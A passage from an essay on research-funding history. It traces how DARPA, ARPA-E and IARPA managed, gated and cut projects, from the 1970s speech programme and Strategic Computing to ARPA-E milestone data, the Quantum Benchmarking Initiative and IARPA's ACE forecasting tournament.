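ARPA had paid for an early version of this approach, Baker's Dragon, which was unusual at Carnegie Mellon because it was statistical. Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on it with him, left for IBM in 1975, before the programme ended. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA gave the company the first of several contracts in 1986, and in 1997 the company released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

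DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, through its Strategic Computing programme. Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI and MIT took part again. This time, managers and researchers agreed in advance on how to score the systems, and DARPA held annual tests with the National Bureau of Standards, a government body that had no competing system. (IARPA later made independent testing a regular part of its programmes.) AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory, LIMSI, also joined. One of the successful new systems, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, combined statistical models with Harpy's way of searching a network.

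Researchers could now see which techniques worked, and they copied them quickly. Critics thought this narrowed the range of approaches. Shared tests can lock in a research agenda if each new programme starts from the methods that did best in the last round of tests.

### What ending the programme achieved and what it cost

The case for stopping in 1976 is that another five years of funding would probably have gone to much the same teams for much the same approach. Reddy wrote that it would take "many more years of intensive research" to evaluate Hearsay-II's full potential. He may have been right, but researchers can say that about almost any ambitious system at any time. The products that eventually sold relied much more on statistics than on the hand-written knowledge most of the ARPA teams had favoured.

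But ARPA ended funding for everything, including Harpy, which drew on Dragon, and its decision did not rest on a comparison of the two approaches. Statistical recognition continued because IBM was willing to fund it. In a field without such a company, the same decision could have stopped the better method too.

In the last year of work, the deadline also forced each team to make the parts of its system run together, which Carlstrom thought very good for them, but it left little time to find out why anything worked. Woods said his team was "under the gun" and lacked the resources for proper evaluation studies, and Reddy warned that his group would not write elaborate reports until spring 1977. Morton Bernstein of SDC admitted that nobody was sure what each part contributed to a system.

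Carlstrom compared the systems to moon rocks and said that ARPA, having collected them, should spend a year studying them. The agency eventually paid for such a study after Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research pressed for it, but the reports did not come out until 1979 and 1980. A year of analysis straight after the tests would have cost far less than a second programme, and the systems' builders would still have been there to answer questions.

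## The Strategic Computing programme, 1983–1993

DARPA returned to speech research in 1984 as one part of the Strategic Computing programme, a ten-year plan to build intelligent machines. The programme cost just over $1 billion, on top of the agency's ordinary computing budget. DARPA wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software at the same time, and to use them in three military demonstrations on a fixed timetable.

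*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a history of the programme based on documents and interviews with the people who ran it. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew funding before it was finished, and never gave Roland and Shiman full access to its files. They found better documents in former employees' garages and attics.

### The plan and the money

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the plan as a pyramid. Shared facilities, such as network access and a chip-making service, were at the bottom. Faster chips came next, then new kinds of computer, especially parallel machines, in which many processors work at once. AI software would run on these computers, and military applications would use the software.

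Kahn didn't want to say when each advance would arrive. He thought research differed from an engineering project like Apollo because each result changes what is worth trying next. His director, Robert Cooper, had to sell the programme to Congress, which was worried about Japan's new Fifth Generation computer project, so he wanted applications with dates. The Good Science Project thinks Cooper succeeded in Washington largely because he was willing to promise them. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just come from Xerox, rewrite the plan. After asking specialists how far their fields could get in five or ten years, Kahn supplied the dates on condition that the document named no author.

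Each application was for one of the armed services:

- The army would get an autonomous land vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back. It depended most on computer vision.
- The air force would get a pilot's associate, a cockpit assistant that understood speech, monitored the aircraft and helped with tactics.
- The navy would get a battle-management system that took questions in ordinary English, simulated possible actions and drafted plans of operations.

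All three also needed very large expert systems. The vehicle's expert system would have about 6,500 rules and apply 7,000 a second, while existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision system needed a computer that could run at least 10 billion instructions a second, but the computers of 1983 ran 30 to 40 million.

The vehicle depended on vision software, which depended on parallel computers, which depended on better chips. But DARPA started work on all of them at the same time, so the people designing the vehicle had to plan around parts that nobody had invented yet. If a part was late, they could postpone a demonstration or make do with what was already on sale.

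The money also fell short. The plan called for about $600 million in the first five years, starting with $50 million in 1984.

| Fiscal year | Planned, $ million | Available, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

Over these four years, DARPA had about a quarter less money than planned. Some of the chip research moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. A deficit-reduction law then cut defence research in 1986, and because Reagan exempted missile defence, other programmes lost more. Managers of parallel computing had expected nearly $40 million that year and got less than $25 million. The vehicle and battle-management teams did not get parallel machines they had been counting on.

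### The autonomous land vehicle

Clint Kelly, who ran the vehicle programme, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, then added about 20 per cent to their answers. They objected, and he settled for a schedule that he thought too easy and they thought too hard.

DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle in August 1984, for $10.6 million over 42 months. The university and company teams meant to supply its vision software got their contracts later, some in January 1985, some that August and the last in 1986. DARPA also scheduled an extra demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one in the plan, when several of the teams had not yet signed a contract.

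The vehicle was an eight-wheeled fibreglass box ten feet high. Martin Marietta bought most of its parts off the shelf and used road-following software from the University of Maryland. In May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, slower than walking pace, and steered by computer vision for 870 of them. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle.

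Vision then proved much harder than expected. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and mud tracked onto the road disrupted the vehicle's vision, and its behaviour could change from one day to the next. Maryland's first program sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The second treated the ground as perfectly flat. A third could handle hills but not curves, and a fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Martin Marietta therefore put the fourth off until the second phase of the contract and used simpler software in the meantime.

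The timetable also kept researchers away from the vehicle. They were supposed to test experimental software on it, but Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests of its own in the two months before one demonstration, which left little time for theirs. Carnegie Mellon therefore asked for its own vehicles, and DARPA's AI managers agreed to fund them. They had hoped for five but could afford only one, a converted van called Navlab. Researchers could run risky software on it at low speed, and failures would not be embarrassing.

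The parts of the plan began to work together in 1987. Warp, a parallel computer that Carnegie Mellon had developed under the programme, arrived that summer. A team from Hughes, another contractor, used the vehicle for the first cross-country drive in which a machine chose its own route, avoiding gullies, bushes and steep slopes. In November the vehicle reached 20 km/h on a road and steered around plastic dustbins.

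The next day, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met at the test site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, at $3–4 million a year, but few researchers wanted to use it. The army had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency and a month into the second phase, which was to have used Maryland's better software.

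### Schwartz's cuts to AI

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over the computing office in the autumn of 1987. He compared the office to a swimmer struggling towards a chosen destination whatever the current, and wanted it to act like a surfer, who waits for a good wave. IBM had told him that it spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japan in mainframe computers, so he doubted that DARPA could push a whole field forward with its smaller budget.

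Schwartz did not think AI was impossible, but he compared DARPA's pursuit of it to trying to row to the moon, where adding rowers would not help. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, he argued that AI had found no general principles and that expert systems worked through clever programming for narrow tasks. Strategic Computing was paying Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to build general-purpose tools for making expert systems. If Schwartz was right, those tools were unlikely to work.

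The office's budget for AI and robotics, counting both Strategic Computing and ordinary research, fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Schwartz told the two companies to expect nothing after their current contracts. But he gave more money to speech recognition and Navlab, and started new work on machine learning and on models of the brain.

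West Coast researchers each had fifteen minutes to justify their funding, standing at the far end of a hotel dining hall. Richard Fikes of IntelliCorp called the experience "Kafkaesque". At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy presented three years of measured progress in speech, language and driving, and Schwartz replied that he saw no new ideas. Edward Feigenbaum, however, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

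Robert Simpson, one of DARPA's AI managers, defended the field inside the agency. He listed more than eighty AI systems that were in use or had working prototypes, and said the price of one bomber could fund AI research for a decade. Schwartz was not persuaded, but Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

The best evidence for Schwartz's view of expert systems comes from Frederick Hayes-Roth, who ran research at Teknowledge, a company whose funding Schwartz cut. Hayes-Roth remembered Schwartz arriving with "his knife out", but wrote in 1993 that the expert systems of that generation had no hope of producing general, human-like intelligence. Teknowledge's own tool had come in late and found no commercial market. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, also suggests that the time was not ripe for many of the programme's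 goals. Schwartz made much the same judgement in 1987, without the benefit of hindsight.

### The second AI winter

By 1985 some AI researchers feared an "AI winter" in which DARPA's vehicles failed, start-ups collapsed and nobody could get money for anything called AI. Much of this happened, but the market's fall and DARPA's cuts had different causes.

The commercial AI market began to collapse before Schwartz made his cuts, so they can't have caused the collapse. Lisp machines were expensive computers built to run Lisp programs, and by 1987 ordinary workstations had become powerful enough to replace them. Companies selling expert systems had also promised more than they could deliver, and their investors were losing patience. *AI winter*, a timeline of the field's setbacks, dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987 and the end of new AI spending by Strategic Computing to 1988.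 The second entry overstates the change, since Schwartz was starting new AI projects, but the order is right.

Roland and Shiman think, however, that the companies' troubles helped create the mood in which Schwartz acted. DARPA had also tied its contractors to the declining technology. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, wanted software in the more widely used language C, but Teknowledge's second DARPA contract didn't allow it to spend the money on translating its tool from Lisp.

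### What survived

The naval system was the most successful. DARPA installed it beside the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, where officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 one of its expert systems could do in ninety minutes what had taken the staff fifteen hours, and the navy used it routinely to monitor its ships. Speech recognition also reached its target of 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker.

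The best-known surviving project is DART, a program for planning the movement of troops and supplies. According to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, BBN and another company, ISX, showed military officials an early version in July 1990. They later built a working prototype in eight weeks and delivered it to the US Transportation Command as Operation Desert Storm began in January 1991.

Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. In a bolder version of the claim, DART had repaid thirty years of DARPA's AI spending by 1995. Roland and Shiman give no calculation, and any figure would depend on what the same planning would have cost without DART. The prototype also came too late for the first months of the military build-up, which began in August 1990. DART was clearly useful, but these claims are weak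 evidence of its value in dollars. DART also does not settle the argument over the cuts, because Simpson could cite it as proof that AI paid off, and Schwartz as proof that programs written for one task worked better than general tools.

The pilot's associate ended worse. Lockheed's version did very well in a March 1988 demonstration. A government commission had recently urged DARPA to build more prototypes for the armed services, and the agency then told the air force to produce a system that would work in an existing aircraft with existing computers. Lockheed's engineers chose a safer design. Officials called the final version of 1992 a complete success, but Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, considered it a failure. No such system was in service by the end of the decade.

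### What the changes of manager did

A plan with this many connected parts needed someone to coordinate them, but most of the people who understood it soon left. Cooper, Kahn and Conway all went in 1985, as did Ronald Ohlander, the AI manager. Ohlander had worked out a way to connect the research to the applications, in which one contractor in each branch of AI would assemble the others' work and deliver a complete system about every two years. His successors adopted only part of the idea. Saul Amarel, who ran the computing office between Kahn and Schwartz, had little faith in it and encouraged Carnegie Mellon to concentrate on Navlab. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. Short terms suit a project that one person can finish, but they made this programme even harder to coordinate.

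Schwartz, like Heilmeier, had not planned the work he inherited, and he could stop paying for general-purpose expert systems while their supporters were asking for more time. The milestones had little to do with his decisions. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle after it had passed its public demonstrations, and the progress measured at Carnegie Mellon did not impress him. A manager who judges work by its ideas can stop a project that is passing the wrong tests, but the researchers have no agreed standard for challenging the decision.

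Some of the cuts look right in hindsight. Schwartz kept the cheaper research vehicle, and a later Navlab drove at up to 62 miles per hour on a highway using neural networks, which the original plan had largely ignored. DARPA seems more likely to have acted too soon with the pilot's associate, which it redirected just after a successful test. DARPA also stopped the land vehicle before anyone could learn how better software would perform on the new computer.

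Schwartz was not a neutral judge either. He had helped develop a parallel computer at New York University, had applied to Strategic Computing for money to build it, and thought parallel computing was the technology to pursue. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what would have happened if the programme had backed networking instead of AI, since Tim Berners-Lee was creating the World Wide Web with almost no money. DARPA's networking manager had kept his field out of Strategic Computing in 1983 to avoid the politics, and by the time networking joined, the National Science Foundation was leading the work.

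DARPA made parallel computing the programme's new priority. Stephen Squires, who had managed that work since the programme's early days, took charge of Strategic Computing in 1989 and aimed for a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. Parallel computers became much faster but remained very hard to program. In May 1993, congressional auditors reported that DARPA had put too much emphasis on hardware and had bought few new machines from rivals of its two favoured suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines. Squires lost his job that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

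Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, and almost no one noticed. DARPA had published no annual report on it since 1988 and had moved the project's parallel-computing work into a larger federal programme under another name. DARPA never gave Congress a formal account of whether the original plan had worked.

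## How projects are gated and cut: ARPA-E and DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

Milestones had little to do with which Strategic Computing projects survived. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2008, made more use of go/no-go milestones. These were dated tests, also called phase gates, that a project had to pass to keep its funding.

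DARPA has let very few outsiders study its internal records. ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version of DARPA, gave researchers data on hundreds of projects, so most of the evidence on how often gates stop work comes from ARPA-E.

### How an agency keeps the right to stop

A funder that may want to stop a project early has to reserve the right to do so in the award. One common method in US government contracting is to divide the work into a base period and one or more options. The agency and the team agree at the outset on the work and price for every period, but the agency commits only to the base period. Near the end of that period, the agency can exercise the first option, in which case the team must continue on the agreed terms, or let it lapse without having to show that the team did anything wrong.

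ARPA-E sets aside the money for a whole project, often three years' worth, at the start, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). It does this because for much of its life it has faced the risk that its budget would fall to zero the next year. The law requires the agency to set go/no-go milestones, and it can terminate a project that misses them.

An ARPA-E project continues unless someone decides to stop it, whereas a project with an option ends by default. An ARPA-E manager who is unsure, busy or about to leave is therefore more likely to let a weak project continue than a manager who would have to exercise an option.

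NASA has used a stricter method with space companies, in which each company proposes its own milestones and receives money only when it reaches them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group, wants the government to copy this method for reactors, and recommends it for demonstrating technology that is close to market. It would suit university laboratories badly, since few could pay their staff for a year while waiting to reach a milestone.

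Economists call the right to change course later a "real option". Azoulay and colleagues list five: the rights to delay, abandon, shrink, expand or redirect a project. To see why the right to abandon is valuable, suppose a project costs $3 million and has a one-in-four chance of producing something worth $8 million. A funder that commits the full amount at the start loses $1 million on average (a quarter of $8 million, minus $3 million). But suppose the first year costs $1 million and shows whether the idea works. The funder can then spend the other $2 million only on an idea that works, and it gains $0.5 million on average (a quarter of $6 million, minus $1 million), provided the first year's results are reliable.

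Most changes to a project are less drastic than abandoning it. Thunell (2024), in *ARPA-E Procurement*, lists routine changes such as extra time without extra money, additional funds, a revised statement of work, and personnel changes.

### What ARPA-E did with its projects

Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed ARPA-E's internal data as consultants to the National Academies, whose assessment contains most of the figures below. They later published *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), a study of how the agency manages risk. By the end of 2015, ARPA-E had started 471 projects, and 234 had finished. The average award was $2.3 million and the largest was $9.1 million. Projects were planned to last from six months to four years.

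Each quarter the team reports its progress, and the manager (a "program director" at ARPA-E) rates the project. Green means it is meeting its milestones. Yellow means it has missed some but can recover. Red means it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. Managers gave green in 55 per cent of quarters, yellow in 38 per cent and red in 7 per cent. This is how ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

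| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red ratings improved within three months, so ending every project at its first red rating would have stopped some that later recovered. But the table covers only projects that continued, and a rating can also improve because the manager has relaxed a milestone.

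ARPA-E rarely terminated projects early. The National Academies report that it terminated 25 of 440 completed projects, or about 6 per cent, but the same chapter elsewhere counts only 234 completed projects, which would make the rate 11 per cent. The larger total probably includes projects that were still running, and ARPA-E may have stopped some of those later.

Changes were much more common. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and in 17 per cent this happened about once a year or more. Both figures are probably too low, because the database did not reliably record changes to a milestone's target or due date. Budgets and timelines were more likely to grow than to shrink. On average, ARPA-E added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its length.

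Projects with good ratings were more likely to get extra money, and those that missed major milestones were far more likely to lose all their funding. All but three of the terminated projects were rated red in their last quarter. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that managers changed timelines especially often and reacted more strongly to poor results than to good ones.

The study also compared projects that ARPA-E had cut with uncut projects that ended up about the same size. The cut projects were less likely to produce short-term results. The comparison can't show whether managers had correctly picked out the weak projects or the cuts themselves did the damage. A team that suddenly loses its final year may have to stop just before it has anything to publish.

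Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make this kind of public research funding more productive when the agency also takes large risks at the start. An agency can more easily try projects that reviewers disagree about if it can stop them after a year. ARPA-E takes such risks, and about half its projects would not have been funded on reviewers' scores alone. Goldstein and Kearney found no significant drop in short-term performance from choosing projects this way.

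The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one young agency and a small group of connected researchers. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the National Academies committee that Goldstein and Kearney advised, and the four then wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* together. Nobody ran similar projects without gates for comparison.

### How a manager decides to end a project

The National Academies describe milestone reviews as discussions more than pass-or-fail tests. When a team misses a milestone, the manager and technical staff ask what the team has learned and why it fell short. If the target was too ambitious, they may lower or postpone it, or drop it if the team is unlikely to reach it before the project ends. They may also make the next milestone harder if the team meets one easily.

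A manager who sees no way for a project to recover recommends termination, and ARPA-E's director decides. No fixed number of red quarters triggers termination. The National Academies defend this discretion with the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months. Under a rule that ended any project after two red quarters, the team would lose its project for a reason unrelated to its idea. Some projects had several red quarters in a row and still finished.

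ARPA-E's SWITCHES programme paid for 14 projects on high-power transistors made from materials such as gallium nitride and diamond instead of silicon. Its manager, Tim Heidel, and a small support team were in contact with each project at least ten times a year and documented every change of milestone. They cancelled two projects within two years. The National Academies praised this as robust oversight, but said in the same assessment that it was too early to tell whether ARPA-E had picked the right ideas and researchers. The cancellations are good evidence that Heidel was willing to stop projects, but nobody could yet know whether he had stopped the right ones.

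ARPA-E's records also allow a rough test of the claim that new managers find it easier to cut work they did not start. About 70 per cent of projects changed manager at least once. After allowing for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length, Goldstein and Kearney found no relationship between a change of manager and either early termination or the final rating.

This is weak evidence against the fresh-eyes argument. Twenty-five terminations are too few to reveal a moderate effect. A project that ends after one year also has less time to change manager than one that lasts three, which could hide a real tendency for new managers to cut projects. The National Academies concluded instead that turnover at least does no harm. They also heard from the Energy Department's electricity office, where managers typically stay for a very long time. They report that managers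 there had developed constituencies among researchers, which made frank debate about new programmes harder.

### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA publishes the stages of its current Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in unusual detail. Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems, such as single atoms or particles of light, to do some calculations that would take ordinary computers far too long. Companies disagree about how to build one. The programme began in July 2024 to find out whether any approach can produce an industrially useful machine by 2033. DARPA defines a machine as industrially useful if its computational value exceeds its cost.

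| | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Describes a complete machine and a plausible way to build it soon | Plans the research, identifies the risks, and says which prototypes would reduce them | Works with the government to check that the machine can be built as designed and will work |
| Most it can receive | $1 million | $15 million | $300 million |
| Companies active in October 2026 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

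Stage A lasts six months. According to *DARPA's quantum benchmarking push* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), 16 companies took part in the first round. Eleven moved to the second stage in November 2025 (Washington Technology, *11 companies move to second stage of DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative*, 2025). Eleven months later, DARPA promoted four of them to Stage C: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ. DARPA's programme page gives no end date for Stage C apart from the 2033 target.

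Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the last stage by another route. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* explains that both were already in a smaller pilot programme whose final phase has the same technical goals.

Most of the cutting so far seems to have happened at the first gate. The seven companies now in Stage B and the four that have moved on to Stage C add up to the original eleven, which suggests that DARPA has not yet dropped any company from Stage B. DARPA's list is an imperfect guide, however, because a company that has passed one stage disappears from it until it signs a contract for the next. Negotiating a new contract for each stage gives DARPA even more freedom than an option would, because it has not agreed a price for the later work in advance.

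DARPA recruits outside experts through a separate call for proposals to check the companies' plans and hardware. Outside checks are useful because a company trying to attract investors has reason to be optimistic about its own design. IBM (2026) says the experts will test its hardware, systems engineering and overall design to judge whether it can build a fault-tolerant machine, one that keeps working correctly despite errors in its parts.

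The government has other interests in the results, though. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced the four promotions and a conditional $150 million loan to PsiQuantum on the same day, according to *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026). The department is now a potential lender to a company whose technology its own agency is assessing. DARPA has also published a forecast that at least one company will probably succeed by 2033. Both facts make independent testers more important, though neither shows that the assessment is biased.

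### Cutting against a standard or against rivals

DARPA judges each company in the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative against the same goal, so all of them could pass, or none. It says the programme "is not a competition between performers". The six companies in Stage C are each pursuing a different technology: neutral atoms, silicon, superconducting circuits, trapped ions, topological qubits and light.

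The usual alternative is down-selection, in which the agency compares teams and funds fewer of them in the next phase. *Methods for Employing Real Options Models to Mitigate Risk*, a dissertation on government research, describes contests that start with several projects and end with one successful project. IARPA cut teams from a forecasting tournament in the 2010s by comparing them with each other.

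Comparing rival teams keeps costs predictable and doesn't require the agency to know in advance how good a result is possible. But the agency keeps the best team even if all of them are poor, and may cut an excellent team because others are better. Teams also have a reason to withhold useful findings from one another, and comparing them requires a common task, which the speech programme lacked.

A fixed standard avoids those problems but can become very expensive. If all six companies in Stage C received the maximum, DARPA would spend $1.8 billion on that stage alone. DARPA promises to evaluate all viable approaches only as far as its funding allows, so companies that deserve promotion could still have to compete for money.

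The standard may also shift before 2033. A quantum computer's value depends on what people can use it for and on how well ordinary computers do the same job, and both can change by then. The Department of War plans for DARPA to hold workshops on applications, starting before January 2027. Some companies have already reached the last stage, but the department is still working out what these machines would be good for.

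DARPA's most useful decision for avoiding lock-in may have been to let new companies in, because gates that only remove teams cannot add new approaches. In *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026), it invited companies it had not yet funded to apply for Stage A and expressed particular interest in new approaches. If a better kind of quantum computer appears in 2026, its developers do not have to wait for the existing programme to finish before applying.

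### What gates cost

People will work towards a test if they know it decides their funding. Neither Goldstein and Kearney nor the National Academies measured how often this happened at ARPA-E, so the clearest examples are still Carnegie Mellon's restrictive grammar and Martin Marietta's demonstrations.

Targets can also shape a field long after a programme ends. In 2010, ARPA-E started a grid electricity storage programme and required every applicant to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. According to Azoulay and colleagues, that figure became the industry's usual benchmark. It probably helped by giving companies a definite goal, but a cost benchmark could draw attention away from other qualities, such as how long a battery lasts. Applicants also only had to predict that they could reach the figure, and predictions are much easier to adjust than measurements.

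Managers can weaken gates too. ARPA-E often changed milestones, which could mean that its managers learned from results or that they spared projects they liked. The agency recorded that a milestone had changed but not exactly why, so its records don't show which. According to the National Academies, establishing cause and effect would require those reasons and a comparison group. Recording the reason at the time would take little effort, and it would let a later manager see whether a project had passed its original tests or only easier ones.

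The loss of good slow work is harder to measure, because nobody knows what a cancelled project would have found. Azoulay and colleagues cite a comparison of similarly qualified biomedical scientists. Those funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who could choose and change their direction, published more high-impact papers than those funded by the National Institutes of Health for projects with aims fixed in advance. This supports giving researchers freedom, but it does not test gates directly, and gates run by a flexible manager may do less harm than a rigid plan.

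DARPA's experience under Tether suggests the same. While he was increasing the use of go/no-go milestones, university researchers' share of DARPA's funding fell by half, although the agency's total budget stayed about the same. He was also moving DARPA towards applied military work, which could explain much of the fall.

Managers can also misjudge persistence. In *Escalation and premature termination in MIS projects*, a study of lock-in to failing business information systems projects, Chulkov and Desai (2008) argue that continuing can be sensible if the next stage will reduce uncertainty, and that a firm that mistakes this for stubbornness will stop too soon. To avoid both stopping too soon and continuing too long, a manager has to weigh what the next year of work would reveal against what it would cost, and ignore the money already spent.

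The power to stop or change a project can also be used for reasons unrelated to the project's results. In 2017 the Energy Department reviewed its awards against the new administration's priorities, and GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that the uncertainty delayed ARPA-E projects and made it harder for teams to keep or hire staff. In a later, larger review, the department told Congress in April 2026 that it would keep or modify 1,951 of 2,271 projects, according to Boyea, Daly and colleagues in *What Exactly Does “Rescoping” Mean?* Clean Air Task Force's *Continued uncertainty* (2026) includes ARPA-E among the offices with awards on the department's list. Some teams had to revise their projects to suit the administration, for example by cutting work on solar power.

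Another office in the same department pays for large clean-energy demonstrations. It had divided its projects into phases and arranged independent assessments to reduce bias in its decisions. GAO reports that the office lost 85 per cent of its staff between January and June 2025, including everyone who carried out those assessments.

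## IARPA's independent testing: the ACE forecasting tournament and TrojAI

ARPA-E's managers rate each team against its milestones and can also relax those milestones. At IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, a separate test-and-evaluation team measures performance. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said the agency spent a quarter of its budget on testing and reviewed its contracts every six months to decide whether to keep funding them.

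### What a test team does

Maxwell, in *The Role of Test and Evaluation in Social and Behavioral Sciences*, describes how his research centre at the University of Maryland helped test Babel, an IARPA programme on searching recorded speech in many languages. The testers advised on which 26 languages to use, so that the performers would have to cope with very different grammars and writing systems. They also developed ways to check that the transcriptions were accurate. In such programmes the performers get some of the data to train their systems, and the testers keep back the answers to the rest for grading. A test team usually combines staff from a government laboratory, a university centre and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency.

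The testers withhold the answers because performers who have seen them can tune a system to them, even unintentionally, so that it scores higher than it would on new data. The programme manager is also a poor choice to score the systems, because the manager picked the teams and argued for the programme.

Independent testing still leaves the manager a good deal of power. IARPA's managers develop the test criteria themselves, according to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, and Maxwell describes test teams as working under the manager's leadership. The manager can also choose how to respond to a bad score. But independent testing makes it much harder for the manager to decide afterwards that disappointing results were good enough.

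Test scores don't show why a system did well or badly. Babel's systems did far better on some languages than on others, for no obvious reason, and the programme had money only for preliminary research into why. Forty years earlier, ARPA's speech programme had also ended without an explanation for its systems' scores.

### The ACE tournament

IARPA called for proposals for the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme in June 2010. It wanted better ways to combine many people's judgements into forecasts of world events. IARPA's *ACE Proposers Day Brief* required the methods to be substantially more accurate than both a simple average of the crowd's forecasts and conventional prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast.

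Five teams won contracts. Most of the researchers worked at universities, but one contract went to Applied Research Associates, a New Mexico company (CNAS, 2011). Each team recruited its own volunteers and developed its own methods. IARPA posed roughly 100 to 150 questions a year, and every day each team sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

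The evaluator used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. An outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gave Berlusconi a 90 per cent chance of leaving and a 10 per cent chance of staying. He resigned in November 2011, so the score for that forecast is:

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02

If he had stayed, it would have been:

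(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62

Zero is the best possible score and 2 the worst. Someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.5. The evaluator averaged scores over the days a question was open, so forecasters who were right early scored better. A forecaster who said 50 per cent for the first half of the period and 90 per cent for the second would get 0.26 if the event happened.

The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is lowest, and so best, when q equals p. Forecasters therefore worsen their expected score by exaggerating to look decisive or moving towards 50 per cent to look safe.

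IARPA compared the teams with the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts. *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) gives the targets as improvements of 20 per cent in the first year, then 30, 40 and 50 per cent in the next three. These are presumably reductions in the Brier score, so if the control group scored 0.40, a team would have needed 0.20 to reach the fourth-year target.

### The Good Judgment Project's results

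Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the Good Judgment Project, the winning team. Tetlock says the team beat the fourth-year target in the first year and every year after.

| Season | Target | Questions scored | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, September 2011 to April 2012 | 20% | 85 | Over 50% |
| Year 2, June 2012 to April 2013 | 30% | 114 | Over 50% |
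| Year 3 | 40% | About 300 over Years 3 and 4 | Over 50% |
| Year 4, ending in 2015 | 50% | (see Year 3) | Over 50% |

Sources differ on the exact margin. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, say that the project's best methods beat the control group by 60 per cent and the other teams by 40 per cent. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports a lead of about 70 per cent over the benchmark. The 60 and 70 per cent figures may be based on different comparison groups, since Tetlock and colleagues compare their methods with untrained volunteers who worked alone. Most of the detailed numbers come from the winners. A forum user who looked for each team's yearly Brier scores found the details "oddly elusive" (*What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*). The lead itself is still hard to doubt, because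 the winners did not score their own forecasts.

In 2013, after two seasons, IARPA funded the Good Judgment Project for two more years and suspended its contracts with the other four teams, as Mellers recalls in *The Good Judgment Project*, published in Communications of the ACM. The government case study reports that four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough forecasters. Tetlock blamed his rivals' management, not their expertise, and admitted that his earlier work had given his own team a better reputation with volunteers. The scores may therefore have partly measured how well each team ran a large volunteer project, not just the quality of its research ideas.

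The losing teams had also made useful discoveries, including a way to tell which group members were contributing and which were copying the rest. Another was that correcting each person's habitual over- or underconfidence before averaging their forecasts improves the result. After the cut, IARPA could still compare the winner with the control group, but it could no longer learn whether a rival approach would have caught up.

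### Which methods worked

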